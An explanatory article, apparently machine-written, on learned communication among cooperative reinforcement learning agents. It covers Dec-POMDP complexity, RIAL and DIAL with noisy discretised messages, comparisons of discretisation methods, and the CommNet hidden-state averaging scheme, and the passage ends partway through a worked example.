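# Learned communication among reinforcement learning agents: shared hidden states, differentiable messages and the limits of team size

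## Teams in which each agent sees only part of the world

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in one environment. With learned communication, the agents can send one another messages whose meanings nobody sets beforehand. The messages acquire meaning during training, because a team that uses them well earns more reward. This can be useful when no single agent can sense everything relevant to its decision. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2004), Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of rovers on Mars that carry out separate experiments and then have to meet. A car approaching a junction hidden by a tall hedge faces a similar problem. Most of the research deals with fully cooperative teams, whose members all receive the same reward.

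### How one agent learns

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. It aims for a large total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, or into a probability for each available action, and learning means changing that rule. In value-based methods the policy changes indirectly, because the agent estimates the total reward to expect after each action, called Q, and favours actions with a high Q. After every step it shifts the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it just got plus the highest Q for the next step. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when high reward followed it.

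In current systems the policy or the Q estimate is nearly always a neural network, a function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Input values pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The gradient gives, for every weight, how much the error (or the expected reward) would change if that weight rose a little. Training computes the gradient, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error (or raises the expected reward), and repeats this many thousands of times. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, and it works only if every operation has a slope. Choosing one symbol from a fixed list has no slope, and this limitation shaped the first successful deep-learning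 methods for communication in 2016.

An agent can rarely act well on its latest observation alone, because it may need to remember something it can no longer see, such as a cyclist who has passed behind a lorry. Amato (2024) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a policy without memory can be arbitrarily worse than one that takes past observations into account. A recurrent network provides this memory through its hidden state, a vector of numbers that it updates at each step using the previous hidden state and the latest observation. The vector has a fixed length however long the history grows, so it can only summarise that history. The network also computes the agent's next action from this vector, so the hidden state reflects what the agent is about to do as well as what it has observed.

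### The decision problem of a team

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In Amato's definition it consists of:

- N agents;
- a set of states s, each a full description of the environment at one moment, which the agents do not observe directly;
- a set of actions for each agent, whose simultaneous choices make up the joint action (a₁, …, a_N);
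- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action;
- a set of local observations for each agent, with the probability of each combination of observations given the joint action and the new state;
- one reward for the whole team, which depends on the state and the joint action;
- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount on later rewards.

Agent i can base its action only on its local history τᵢ, the sequence of its own past observations and actions. Its policy is therefore πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ), the probability of action aᵢ given that history, and the policy of the team is a product of N such factors:

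π(a₁, …, a_N | τ₁, …, τ_N) = π₁(a₁ | τ₁) × … × π_N(a_N | τ_N)

Agent 1's factor does not depend on agent 2's history. Agents can still signal through their behaviour, as when one robot sees another move, but the basic model has no separate channel for messages.

Most researchers train such teams using centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use the true state and all agents' observations and actions. A common design adds a critic, a second network that estimates Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) from this full information and is used to evaluate each policy's action. At execution, each agent acts without the critic, using its local observation and, in the words of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "possibly allowed communication". "Decentralised" thus means that no central controller picks the actions, though agents may still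 communicate. Many systems also use parameter sharing, in which all agents have the same network weights but still behave differently because their observations differ.

Central training helps agents learn, but they still have only partial observations when they act. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* and present messages between agents as one remedy.

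### What a message adds

With a channel, each step has two parts. An agent first receives its observation and chooses a message, which may be a symbol or a vector of d values. It then receives the messages of the others and chooses its action. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, accordingly write down the information of each agent twice per step, before and after sharing, and give the agent two rules: one picks the message from the earlier information, the other picks the action from the later. If mᵢ stands for all the messages that agent i has received so far, the policy for actions changes from

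πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ) to πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ, mᵢ).

The pair (τᵢ, mᵢ) is the agent's effective observation, so the agent's action can now depend on things only a teammate has sensed, even though its own sensors have not changed.

How much this can add has a lower and an upper bound. Mutual information, written I(s; x), measures in bits how far x reduces uncertainty about the state s on average. Writing τ without an index for the histories of all N agents together,

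I(s; τᵢ) ≤ I(s; τᵢ, mᵢ) ≤ I(s; τ).

The left-hand inequality holds because the agent keeps the information it already had when it receives a message. The right-hand inequality holds because senders compute their messages from their own histories, perhaps with some random noise, and this processing cannot add information about the state. For example, if no agent has observed the lorry coming down the hill, the agents cannot learn about it from each other's messages.

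A small example illustrates both bounds. Cars A and B use a blind crossing where A has to yield. At each step each car is at the crossing with probability one half, independently of the other car and of earlier steps, and A can sense only whether A itself is there. Without messages, A must wait whenever it is at the crossing, because B may be there too, so it waits on half of all steps. If B sends one truthful bit, "at the crossing" or "clear", A waits only when both cars are there, which happens on ½ × ½ = ¼ of all steps. A still has to wait on those steps because of the yielding rule. The state consists of two bits, and B's message gives A the one it lacked. A then has all the information the team has, so the upper bound is reached and a longer message would not help.

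Suppose that waiting carries a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of 10. When A is at the crossing and has no message, driving on brings an average penalty of 10 × ½ = 5, so A should wait. The one-bit message therefore reduces the average penalty per step from 0.5 to 0.25.

B's bit is a plain observation, but B could also send a memory, such as a broken-down van it drove past ten steps ago, or an intention, such as a plan to turn off before the crossing. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) lists observations, intentions and experience as kinds of content that agents exchange. The bounds above cover memories, which are old observations. Intentions are different because they concern the sender's next action. Two cars in full view of each other have nothing to learn about the state, but they may still need to settle who goes first.

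Classical theory gives agents little reason to send messages about their intentions. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that if the agents' observations together determine the state, and every message carries the same penalty, then exchanging observations does at least as well as any other language, including one of commitments ("I will wait") or instructions ("bring the tool here"). This holds because the agents plan together beforehand and know each other's policies, so agent A can work out what agent B will do from B's observations. During learning, however, B's policy changes with each update and A has no copy of it, so a statement of intent can give A information that B's raw observations would not. This is one argument for sending hidden states, which Zhang and colleagues describe as encoding both the observation history and policy-relevant information.

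### How hard the problem is

The computation needed to find the best policy depends sharply on what each agent observes, even when the planner has a complete model of the environment. For a single agent that observes the full state, the problem is P-complete, so a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the model. For a single agent with partial observations, it is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) showed that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents that each have their own partial observations. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a guessed solution in exponential time. It provably differs from P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and any exact algorithm most likely needs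 doubly exponential time in the worst case. The result applies to a finite horizon shorter than the number of states.

The 2000 paper extended this to teams of three or more whose observations together determine the state, and left the case of two open. The 2002 journal version, with Robert Givan as a fourth author, also covers teams of two. So the difficulty arises from splitting the facts between the agents, even when no fact is hidden from all of them.

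The proof shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from a tiling puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. Given a set of tile types, rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other, and a required tile for the corner, the task is to decide whether an n × n grid can be tiled. Because n is given in binary, a short input can describe an enormous grid. Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a game for two agents. The environment picks two cells at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its own cell without seeing the other's. The team scores 0 if the two tiles are compatible and −1 if they are not. To be compatible, the same cell must get the same tile, neighbouring cells must obey the rules, and the corner must have its required tile. A team can be sure of scoring 0 only if both agents' policies encode the same correct tiling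 of the whole grid, so finding the best policy solves the puzzle.

If the two agents could tell each other their cells before answering, they would need only a pair of tiles that fits those two cells, not the enormous tiling.

Planning for a decentralised team is hard because the agents' choices depend on one another, not because there are so many policies. For four agents with four actions and five observations each, over ten steps, Amato counts roughly 10 to the power of 23.5 million decentralised joint policies. A central controller that sees all histories has far more policies to choose from, about 10 to the power of 2 × 10²⁸, yet its problem falls in an easier complexity class. It can choose the best joint action for each combination of histories separately, working back from the last step. In a decentralised team, agent 1 has to choose one action for its own history that will work for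 every history agent 2 might have, and agent 2 has to do the same for agent 1's possible histories, so the planner cannot make these choices one at a time.

Free communication removes this obstacle. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2002), Pynadath and Tambe assumed that messages cost nothing and arrive at once and without error, that agents forget nothing, and that a message can hold a whole observation. Under these conditions no team can do better than one in which every agent always sends everything it observes. The argument is one of imitation. Take any other way of communicating, including silence or lying. Agents that have all the observations can work out what each teammate would have sent under that other scheme, and can then act exactly as they would have acted on those messages. So full sharing never earns less. Once all agents have the same information, the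 team is equivalent to one agent that receives all the observations and chooses all the actions. Pynadath and Tambe's results for the cases with some form of observation are these:

| | Each agent observes the full state | Observations together determine the state | Part of the state may stay hidden from all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Messages at a cost | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
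| Free messages | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Treating the team as one agent, as in the bottom row, simplifies the problem less than it seems to. That agent's observations and actions are all the combinations of the members' observations and actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with N. With five actions each, ten agents have almost ten million joint actions. Amato calls sharing all information typically intractable, and the later literature on what to send, when and to whom starts from this problem.

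### Cost, delay and noise

The middle row of the table equals the top one because a general model has to allow any penalty for sending a message, including one so high that no agent ever sends. Goldman and Zilberstein also concluded that adding penalized messages leaves the worst case equally hard. The penalty may represent bandwidth, the risk that a competitor listens in, or the computation that goes into a message. Liu and colleagues subtract it from the team's reward at each step and prove that learning to communicate is computationally intractable in general. They obtain algorithms with guarantees, which need somewhat more than polynomial resources, for a narrower family of problems, roughly those in which an agent whose observations depend on a teammate's action also has the information on which that teammate acted. Deep-learning systems for communication have no such guarantees.

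The two-car example shows how quickly imperfections reduce the value of a message. B's bit saves the team 0.25 per step, so if the penalty for each transmission is more than 0.25, the team does better when B stays silent. A better scheme is for B to send only when it is at the crossing and for A to interpret silence as "clear". This conveys the same information with half the transmissions, so the break-even penalty rises to 0.5.

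Suppose next that the channel flips the bit with probability ε. When A is at the crossing and receives "clear", B is there with probability ε, so driving on carries an expected penalty of 10ε. The average penalty per step becomes 0.25 + 2.5ε, which reaches 0.5, the same as with no message, at an error rate of 10 percent. The message then still carries about 0.53 bits of information about B, but A gains nothing by it. Mutual information limits what an agent can know about the state, but whether that knowledge is enough to change a decision depends on the rewards.

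Delay acts like noise in this example. A bit that arrives one step late describes where B was one step earlier. If each step is independent of the last, as assumed so far, a late bit is useless. If B's status instead stays the same from one step to the next with probability p, a late bit is equivalent to a current bit with error rate 1 − p, and it helps only if p exceeds 0.9. In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of 29 publications, Wittner describes such imperfections as important but less studied. One of the surveyed systems handles a fixed delay by accumulating late messages in a recurrent memory.

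### When extra messages do harm

Receiving a message cannot make an optimal agent worse off, provided that the message carries no penalty and the senders behave as before. The agent can always ignore the message, so its best policy with messages earns at least as much reward as its best policy without them.

A learning agent has to discover from limited experience which inputs to ignore. Suppose that car A receives a bit from each of ten other cars, only one of which ever uses the crossing. The ten bits form 1,024 combinations. If A learned with a plain table that had one row for each combination, it would be at the crossing and see a given combination about once in 2,048 steps. With only the relevant bit, the table would have two rows, and each would come up once in four steps. A neural network generalizes across combinations, so it needs far less experience than the table, but it still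 has to learn that nine of the inputs are irrelevant. The senders are also learning at the same time, so the meaning of a bit may change during training.

Agents given more information do not always perform better. In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) simulated cars at a junction and counted the runs with at least one collision. Cars that used a simple recurrent network and could not communicate failed in 19.5 percent of runs. When a single network took in the observations of all cars at once, the failure rate was 34.8 percent, though it varied widely between repetitions (a standard deviation of 19.7 points). With two other types of network, the fully connected version failed less often than the one without communication. On a harder map, cars that exchanged learned discrete symbols failed about as often as cars that did not communicate,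 28.2 against 26.9 percent. Whether agents use the messages they receive has to be tested separately.

### Protocols before 2016

For most of the field's history, designers avoided these difficulties by writing the protocol themselves. In an example from Sukhbaatar and colleagues, robot footballers broadcast their position and their distance from the ball at each step. KQML, a standard from the 1990s, specified how software agents could communicate. Other designers wrote rules for when to communicate. In a system that Nick Jennings described in 1995, an agent announced that the team had reached its goal as soon as it believed so. In Milind Tambe's STEAM (1997), an agent sent the announcement only if the probability of a coordination failure, times the penalty for that failure, exceeded the penalty for sending the message. Pynadath and Tambe compared such rules with their own formal criterion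 and found that STEAM agents tended to communicate too much in a significant range of settings. However, the exact criterion was not a practical substitute, because evaluating it meant summing over every possible future sequence of states and observations.

A handwritten protocol is only as good as its author's understanding of the task, and it doesn't adapt when the task changes. A few researchers therefore tried to have agents learn the content of messages. Kasai and colleagues used Q-learning in a pursuit game, where predators have to catch prey, and Varshavskaya and colleagues used a related table-based method on other simulated tasks. Giles and Jim used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants of a protocol and keeps the best. These methods were limited to small problems, because a table needs an entry for every situation and an evolutionary search over whole protocols is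 feasible only when there are few of them. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) write in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that heuristics and handcrafted rules dominated this work, and that the evolutionary approach relied on a carefully designed measure of success to speed up learning.

They also point out that a message earns reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. Early in training the receiver does neither, so a sender that happens on a useful signal gets no reward for it and becomes less likely to use it again. A larger table or a faster computer would not have removed this obstacle.

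## Passing gradients through messages (2016)

Foerster and colleagues proposed two ways around this deadlock between sender and receiver, so that a team can learn both halves of a protocol together. At each step in their set-up, an agent picks an action and a message from a fixed set. The message reaches other agents one step later and affects the environment and the reward only through what they then do. A protocol here is a rule that turns every possible history of observations and actions into a sequence of messages, and there are far too many such rules for random search to find a good one.

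### RIAL: choosing a message like an action

In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), an agent learns what to send the same way it learns what to do. Its recurrent network takes in the current observation, the messages other agents sent one step earlier and its own previous hidden state. It outputs one Q-value for each action and one for each message. The agent usually picks the action and message with the highest Q-values, but with 5 percent probability it chooses at random. Separate Q-values for actions and messages keep the network small. With 5 actions and 16 messages, it needs 21 outputs, rather than the 80 it would need to have one for every combination.

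Training applies ordinary Q-learning to both sets of outputs, with two changes that Foerster and colleagues found essential. Deep Q-learning normally stores old experience and trains on it repeatedly. Foerster and colleagues switched this off because a teammate's behaviour may have changed since the experience was stored. They also gave each agent its own previous action and message as inputs.

In RIAL, no gradient passes from one agent to another. If an agent sends "1" and the team later earns a point, the Q-value for sending "1" in that situation goes up, whether or not the message contributed. The agent gets no direct information about what sending "0" would have earned, so it has to try both messages many times while its teammates' behavior is also changing.

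RIAL can use parameter sharing, with the agent's index as an extra input so that agents can still specialise. Otherwise each agent trains its own network and treats its teammates as part of the environment.

### DIAL: sending the receiver's error back

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) makes fuller use of central training. As long as all the networks run in one program, the designer can connect one agent's output directly to another agent's input. A training update then works as follows:

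1. The sender's network computes its Qs for actions and, as a separate output, a message m made of real numbers. There are no Qs for messages.
2. The message skips the step that picks the highest Q. It passes through a small unit that adds noise, and enters the receiver's network at the next step.
3. The receiver computes its own Qs and acts. Its error is the gap between the Q of that action and the Q-learning target (the reward plus the best Q expected afterwards).
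4. Backpropagation works out how the receiver's squared error would change with each of its weights, and also with each number in the incoming message.
5. The calculation continues through the channel into the sender's network and adjusts the sender's weights so that its message would have made the receiver's error smaller.

If L is the receiver's squared error, m̂ the message as received and θ the sender's weights, the chain rule gives the contribution of one message:

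∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂m̂ × ∂m̂/∂m × ∂m/∂θ

A message can also affect what the receiver sends next, and so the errors of other agents several steps later. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the end of the episode. At each step, it adds the message's effect on the next step's errors to its effect on later errors through later messages. The sender gets a gradient for every number in its message under DIAL, but only an error for the one message it chose under RIAL.

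In Foerster and colleagues' network, a DIAL agent's hidden state consists of two recurrent layers of 128 values each. A further small network computes both the Q-values and the message from the upper layer. In the riddle described below, the message is a single number. CommNet, from the same year, sends the hidden state itself, but a DIAL agent has to learn which information in its hidden state is worth sending, and the receiver gets only the message.

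DIAL also scales better to large vocabularies. An eight-bit message needs eight outputs under DIAL, while RIAL needs one output for each of the 256 possible messages.

### Noise that leaves about one bit

The tasks allow only discrete messages at execution, so the real numbers have to become bits once training is over. The discretise/regularise unit, or DRU, prepares the agents for this. During training it computes

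m̂ = logistic(m + n), where n is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ,

and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At execution there is no noise, and the unit outputs 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise.

Without noise, a sender could encode a lot of information in one real number. An output of 0.61 could mean one thing and 0.62 another, but the threshold would then turn both into a 1. Without the logistic function, the sender could make the noise negligible by using very large numbers.

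Foerster and colleagues estimate how much information a noisy message can carry. The logistic function rises from 0.01 to 0.99 as its input moves across a range of about 10, and its output hardly changes beyond that range. They require two values to be six standard deviations of the noise apart for a receiver to distinguish them reliably. With σ = 2, that distance is 12, so at most two values fit, one at or just beyond each end of the range, and the message carries at most one bit.

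The error rates also show why noise encourages a sender to move its messages towards the two ends of the range, where thresholding changes them little. If a sender uses only m = −5 and m = +5, noise with σ = 2 pushes the value across zero about 0.6 percent of the time. If it adds a third value at 0, the receiver would misread that value about 21 percent of the time. In the riddle, messages trained without noise stayed around the middle of the range, while those trained with σ = 2 split into two groups.

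### Why the gradient helps: a two-agent example

An example in the appendix to Foerster and colleagues' paper isolates the difference between the methods. Agent 1 sees a random bit s₁ and agent 2 sees a random bit s₂. Agent 1 sends one bit, and agent 2 then picks an action a, either 0 or 1. The reward is

r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a),

which is +1 if the three numbers add up to an even number and −1 if they do not. Agent 2 can always earn +1 if it knows s₁. If it does not, both of its actions earn 0 on average.

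At the start of training with RIAL, agent 2 ignores the message and acts at random. If s₁ is 0, the four combinations of s₂ and a are equally likely and give rewards of +1, −1, −1 and +1, which average 0 whichever bit agent 1 sends. The average is also 0 if s₁ is 1. Agent 1's Q-value for each message starts at 0, so its expected error is 0 − 0 = 0, and only chance fluctuations can start the agents towards a protocol.

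Under DIAL, agent 1's update is the average of

(Q − r) × ∂Q/∂m × ∂m/∂θ,

where Q is agent 2's estimate and depends on s₂, m and a. A made-up case shows why this does not cancel. Suppose that agent 2's random initial weights make its estimate depend very slightly on the message, so that Q = k·m·(−1)^(s₂ + a) for some small positive k. The first two factors then multiply out to

k²m − k·(−1)^(s₁).

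The sign (−1)^(s₂ + a) appears in both the reward and the slope of Q, and its square is 1, so it cancels. The remaining expression depends on s₁. As long as m is small, each update raises m when s₁ is 0 and lowers it when s₁ is 1. The message starts to encode s₁ before agent 2 has learned to use it, and agent 2 can then learn from the message.

This requires the receiver to be somewhat sensitive to the message. If k were exactly 0, agent 1 would get no gradient either, but random initial weights in a neural network almost always provide a little sensitivity.

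### The switch riddle

Foerster and colleagues based their first test on a puzzle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day the warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees the switch, may change it, and may announce that everyone has now visited the room. The reward is +1 for a correct announcement, which frees all the prisoners, −1 for a wrong one, which is fatal, and 0 if nobody makes an announcement before time runs out. The switch is a one-bit message that only the next visitor can read. With N prisoners the game lasts at most 4N − 6 days, or 6 days for three prisoners and 10 for four.

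Even this small game has a very large number of possible policies. On any day a prisoner is in a cell, in the room with the switch on, or in the room with the switch off. After t days there are 3ᵗ possible histories, and for each history a policy specifies one of four combinations of action and switch position. Over ten days one prisoner has 4^88,572 possible policies, and a team of four has 4^354,288, a number with more than 213,000 digits. The first version of Foerster and colleagues' paper gave the single prisoner's figure as the total for the team.

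They trained RIAL and DIAL both with and without parameter sharing. With three agents, all four variants found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL with parameter sharing was fastest. In the protocol it found, "on" means that one prisoner has visited so far and "off" means two. A newcomer who finds the switch on turns it off, a newcomer who finds it off makes the announcement, and a returning prisoner leaves it alone.

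With four agents, DIAL with parameter sharing did best, and DIAL without it performed about as well as RIAL with it. RIAL without parameter sharing did no better than a team that could not communicate. Agents that share weights use the same protocol from the start, and a change that improves sending for one improves it for all. Agents that learn separately have to arrive at the same protocol independently.

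### The digit games

The other two tests use two agents and MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. In the colour-digit game, each agent sees one digit in red or green, sends one bit, and then picks one of two actions. Its reward is the sum of two parts, one worth ±2 and the other ±1. The sign of the larger part depends on the agent's action, the colour of its own digit and whether the other agent's digit is odd or even. The sign of the smaller part depends on the agent's action, whether its own digit is odd or even, and the colour of the other agent's digit. The receiver can earn about 2 on average if the bit encodes whether the sender's digit is odd or even, but only about 1 if it encodes the colour. The agents therefore have to settle on the better of two workable protocols.

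The rewards have the same structure as in the two-agent example, and the results are consistent with it. DIAL did far better than RIAL, which switched between poor protocols. A team without messages stayed at zero.

In the multi-step game, each agent guesses the other's digit after five steps, and the team gets 0.5 for each correct guess. The agents exchange one bit per step, but the last bit arrives too late to inform the guess, so four bits have to identify one of ten digits. A useful bit sent at the first step brings no reward until the last step. RIAL failed to learn this task, while DIAL reached optimal performance. In 1,000 sampled episodes, Foerster and colleagues found a binary code for the digits. Parameter sharing was again crucial for reaching the best protocol.

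### Small teams and central training

These games involve two to four agents, and the results weaken at four. A conference reviewer of the paper by Foerster and colleagues noted that DIAL with parameter sharing missed the optimal policy for four prisoners despite about ten times as much training as for three, and took this as a sign that the method would not scale. The reviewer raised the score slightly after the authors replied. Another reviewer asked whether DIAL was a general concept or a piece of engineering that made one set of tasks work, a question the experiments could not settle.

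DIAL also depends on conditions that hold in a simulator but often not elsewhere. Backpropagation needs access to both the sender's and the receiver's networks at once, so robots that learn separately in the field could not use DIAL without also sending each other gradients. It also needs whole episodes, in order, because the gradient runs back from later steps to earlier ones. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) studied agents that must first find a place where messages get through, such as a working phone booth in a maze. Their base algorithm learned from isolated steps, so to use DIAL they had to store complete episodes separately and mark the steps at which a message had arrived. They point out that earlier methods assume the channel is always open and the agents know about it in advance.

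Researchers still use DIAL within these limits. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025) compares it with QMix, which uses the global state during training. Each agent guards one part of a simulated computer network and sees only that part. DIAL fell further behind when monitoring missed more attacks, but it did better in some other scenarios, where agents used messages to coordinate their response to threats that monitoring had missed.

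### Continuous in training, discrete in use

DIAL's agents train with real-valued messages but use discrete ones in execution. A third reviewer of Foerster and colleagues' paper asked whether this would hurt performance. The paper's appendix shows that it can, in a shortened version of the multi-step digit game. With two steps, only one discrete bit gets through, which is too little to distinguish ten digits, so the agents benefit during training from encoding more than one bit in each real-valued message. By the six-standard-deviation rule, noise of σ = 0.5 leaves room for about four distinct values. At that noise level, performance after discretisation was only about 0.7 of performance in training. With all five steps the loss disappeared, because the agents can send four bits, which are enough to distinguish ten digits. More noise also closes the gap, but it may lower the reward that the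 agents reach in training.

The gap between training and execution is widest for messages near zero. If a sender outputs m = 0.1 and σ is 2, noise during training pushes the value below zero almost half the time, so the receiver learns that the message carries little information. At execution, the same output always becomes a 1.

Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*, compared the DRU with four alternatives, which differ in what the receiver gets during training:

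- The straight-through estimator sends real bits from the start. Backpropagation then treats the threshold as if it were a line with slope 1. This gives a usable gradient, but not the true one.
- The Gumbel-softmax treats the bit as a random draw and replaces the draw with a smooth approximation.
- The ST-DRU, their own proposal, adds noise and then applies the threshold, so that the receiver gets real bits. The gradient is that of the ordinary DRU.
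- The ST-Gumbel-softmax makes a real random draw and uses the gradient of the smooth approximation.

They tested these on several tasks, with five runs per method and a separate small network for the messages. In a matching game, five agents each get a number from 0 to 255, send one message, and then judge whether all the numbers are equal. The reward is the number of agents that judge correctly. In a noisy version, ten agents each get a 0 or a 1, and half the time the channel flips one bit of a message. In the speaker-listener tasks, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target, and the listener has to move there. Scores in these tasks are negative, and closer to zero is better. For harder tasks, they combined DIAL with COMA, a method that trains each agent's policy with a central critic.

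| Average final score | DRU | Straight-through | Gumbel-softmax | ST-DRU | ST-Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, 5 agents (maximum 5) | 4.60 | 4.97 | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| Matching with flipped bits, 10 agents (maximum 10) | 9.90 | 5.14 | 9.89 | 9.91 | 9.84 |
| Speaker and listener, Q-learning | −22.3 | −32.2 | −21.5 | −30.0 | −24.2 |
| Speaker and listener, COMA | −13.1 | −23.5 | −14.1 | −13.3 | −15.2 |
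| One speaker, several listeners, COMA | −29.3 | −26.8 | −19.6 | −19.5 | −26.8 |

The straight-through estimator came close to the maximum score in the plain matching game after about 5,000 training iterations, before the other methods had begun to improve. Methods with noise first have to learn to send large values, because the noise swamps small ones. But when the channel flipped bits, the straight-through agents scored no better than guessing. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that noise in training also makes agents try out different codes, including ones that still work when there are errors.

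They recommend the ST-DRU as the only method that never failed, but the table supports this less firmly than their wording suggests. On the speaker-listener task with Q-learning, the ST-DRU scored −30.0, well behind the plain DRU, although scores varied a lot between runs. With COMA the two were nearly equal. The main evidence for the ST-DRU comes from the task with several listeners, where a team can reach about −30 without communicating and the DRU averaged little better than that. Before those later tests, Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had found that no method was best everywhere, and that still seems the safer conclusion.

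### Discrete messages with an exact gradient

More recent work tries to remove the gap between continuous messages in training and discrete messages in use. *VQEL* (2025) criticises training with continuous messages and discretising them afterwards, and keeps messages discrete throughout. Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning what to say and how precisely*, extend a method that Freed and colleagues introduced in 2020, in which sender and receiver share the same random numbers. To send a real number z, the sender adds a random ε between −δ/2 and δ/2 and sends the number of the interval of width δ that contains the sum. The receiver takes the middle of that interval and subtracts the same ε.

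Suppose δ is 0.25, z is 0.37 and ε is 0.10. The sum of z and ε, 0.47, falls in the interval from 0.25 to 0.50, so the sender transmits a 1. The receiver takes the interval's midpoint, 0.375, and subtracts 0.10 to get 0.275. This differs from z by 0.095, and the error can never exceed δ/2. Over many draws of ε, the error is evenly spread and independent of z. For the receiver, the procedure is therefore the same as adding noise to z, and the slope of the result with respect to z is exactly 1. The straight-through estimator assumes that slope, whereas here it is correct on average, even though only whole numbers cross the channel. The agents can use the same procedure in training and at execution.

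Kapoor and colleagues tested this in four existing communication systems, with teams of up to 20 agents. In a pursuit game with ten predators, success rates were over 155 percent higher in MAGIC and over 75 percent higher in GA-Comm than with straight-through versions of those systems. At a junction with 20 cars, a straight-through version of another system, TarMAC, remained competitive. They ran each variant five times, and results varied widely on the hardest tasks. Because the method also lets agents vary message length and penalises long messages, the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the better gradient. The method also needs random number generators that stay synchronised between agents. They list this as a key constraint and leave open what happens when the generators fall out of sync.

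Discrete messages may also make training more stable. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), teams of four agents reached similar accuracy on a comparison task with Gumbel-softmax messages and with continuous ones. But the continuous messages collapsed into a degenerate code in 5 of 20 runs, while the discrete messages never did. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it comes from one task and a modest number of runs.

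DIAL's advantage over RIAL does not hold everywhere either. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) compared several learners that could each send two bits. In an arena without physical coupling between the agents, all of them clearly beat a silent team, and both RIAL and the ST-DRU did slightly better than a version of DIAL that picks its messages from a learned codebook. With physical coupling, RIAL still clearly beat the silent team, by 0.196 on a score that averaged 0.691 over 25 runs, but this version of DIAL did not. A hand-engineered sender scored another 0.245 above RIAL, so there was a better protocol that trial and error had not found.

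## Averaging hidden states across a team (2016 to 2017)

At about the same time as DIAL, Sukhbaatar and colleagues developed CommNet, a second method that passes gradients between agents. CommNet agents share their hidden states instead of learning a separate message, and can do so several times before they act. Each agent receives the average of its teammates' hidden states as a single vector. Since all agents get the same reward, Sukhbaatar and colleagues treat the team as one large neural network in which each agent occupies some of the units.

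### From observations to actions

In the basic version, every time step runs as follows, with i standing for an agent and k for a round of communication:

1. An encoder, usually a single layer, turns agent i's observation into a first hidden state hᵢ⁰.
2. Agent i receives the average of the other agents' hidden states: cᵢᵏ = (sum of hⱼᵏ over all j ≠ i) / (N − 1).
3. A small network f combines this average with the agent's own hidden state to give a new one: hᵢᵏ⁺¹ = f(hᵢᵏ, cᵢᵏ).
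4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, two in most of the experiments.
5. A decoder turns the last hidden state into a probability for each action, and the agent draws its action from these.

The first update is an exception because c starts at zero, so f has only the agent's own observation. All agents use the same encoder, f and decoder, though f may have different weights in different rounds. More than one round is useful because the hidden states exchanged in the second round already take the first into account, so agents can react to each other's changed plans.

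Sukhbaatar and colleagues also describe three variants. In the first, each round also receives the original encoding hᵢ⁰, so that the agent doesn't lose track of its own observation. In the second, agents average only the hidden states of teammates within a certain range. The third is recurrent and replaces rounds with time steps, so agents communicate once per action and use the average from one step in the calculation at the next.

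Training uses a policy gradient, which compares the reward that followed each action with a learned baseline's prediction. The messages are real numbers that the network computes before it samples an action, so the gradient of agent 1's action probability flows back through the average into the computations of all its teammates.

### One round by hand

In the simplest case, f multiplies its two inputs by matrices, adds the results and applies a non-linear function σ:

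hᵢᵏ⁺¹ = σ(H hᵢᵏ + C cᵢᵏ).

Suppose that three cars approach a crossing and that each has a hidden state of two values. The first is its readiness to drive on, and the second is how close it is to the crossing. Let H leave a car's own values as they are, and let C subtract the teammates' average closeness from the car's readiness:

H = [1 0; 0 1], C = [0 −1; 0 0], where a semicolon separates the rows.

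The function σ replaces negative numbers with 0. The decoder gives driving a score equal to the car's readiness and braking a fixed score of 1. It then converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which divides each score's exponential by the sum of the two exponentials. The weights in this example are made up, whereas CommNet learns them in training.

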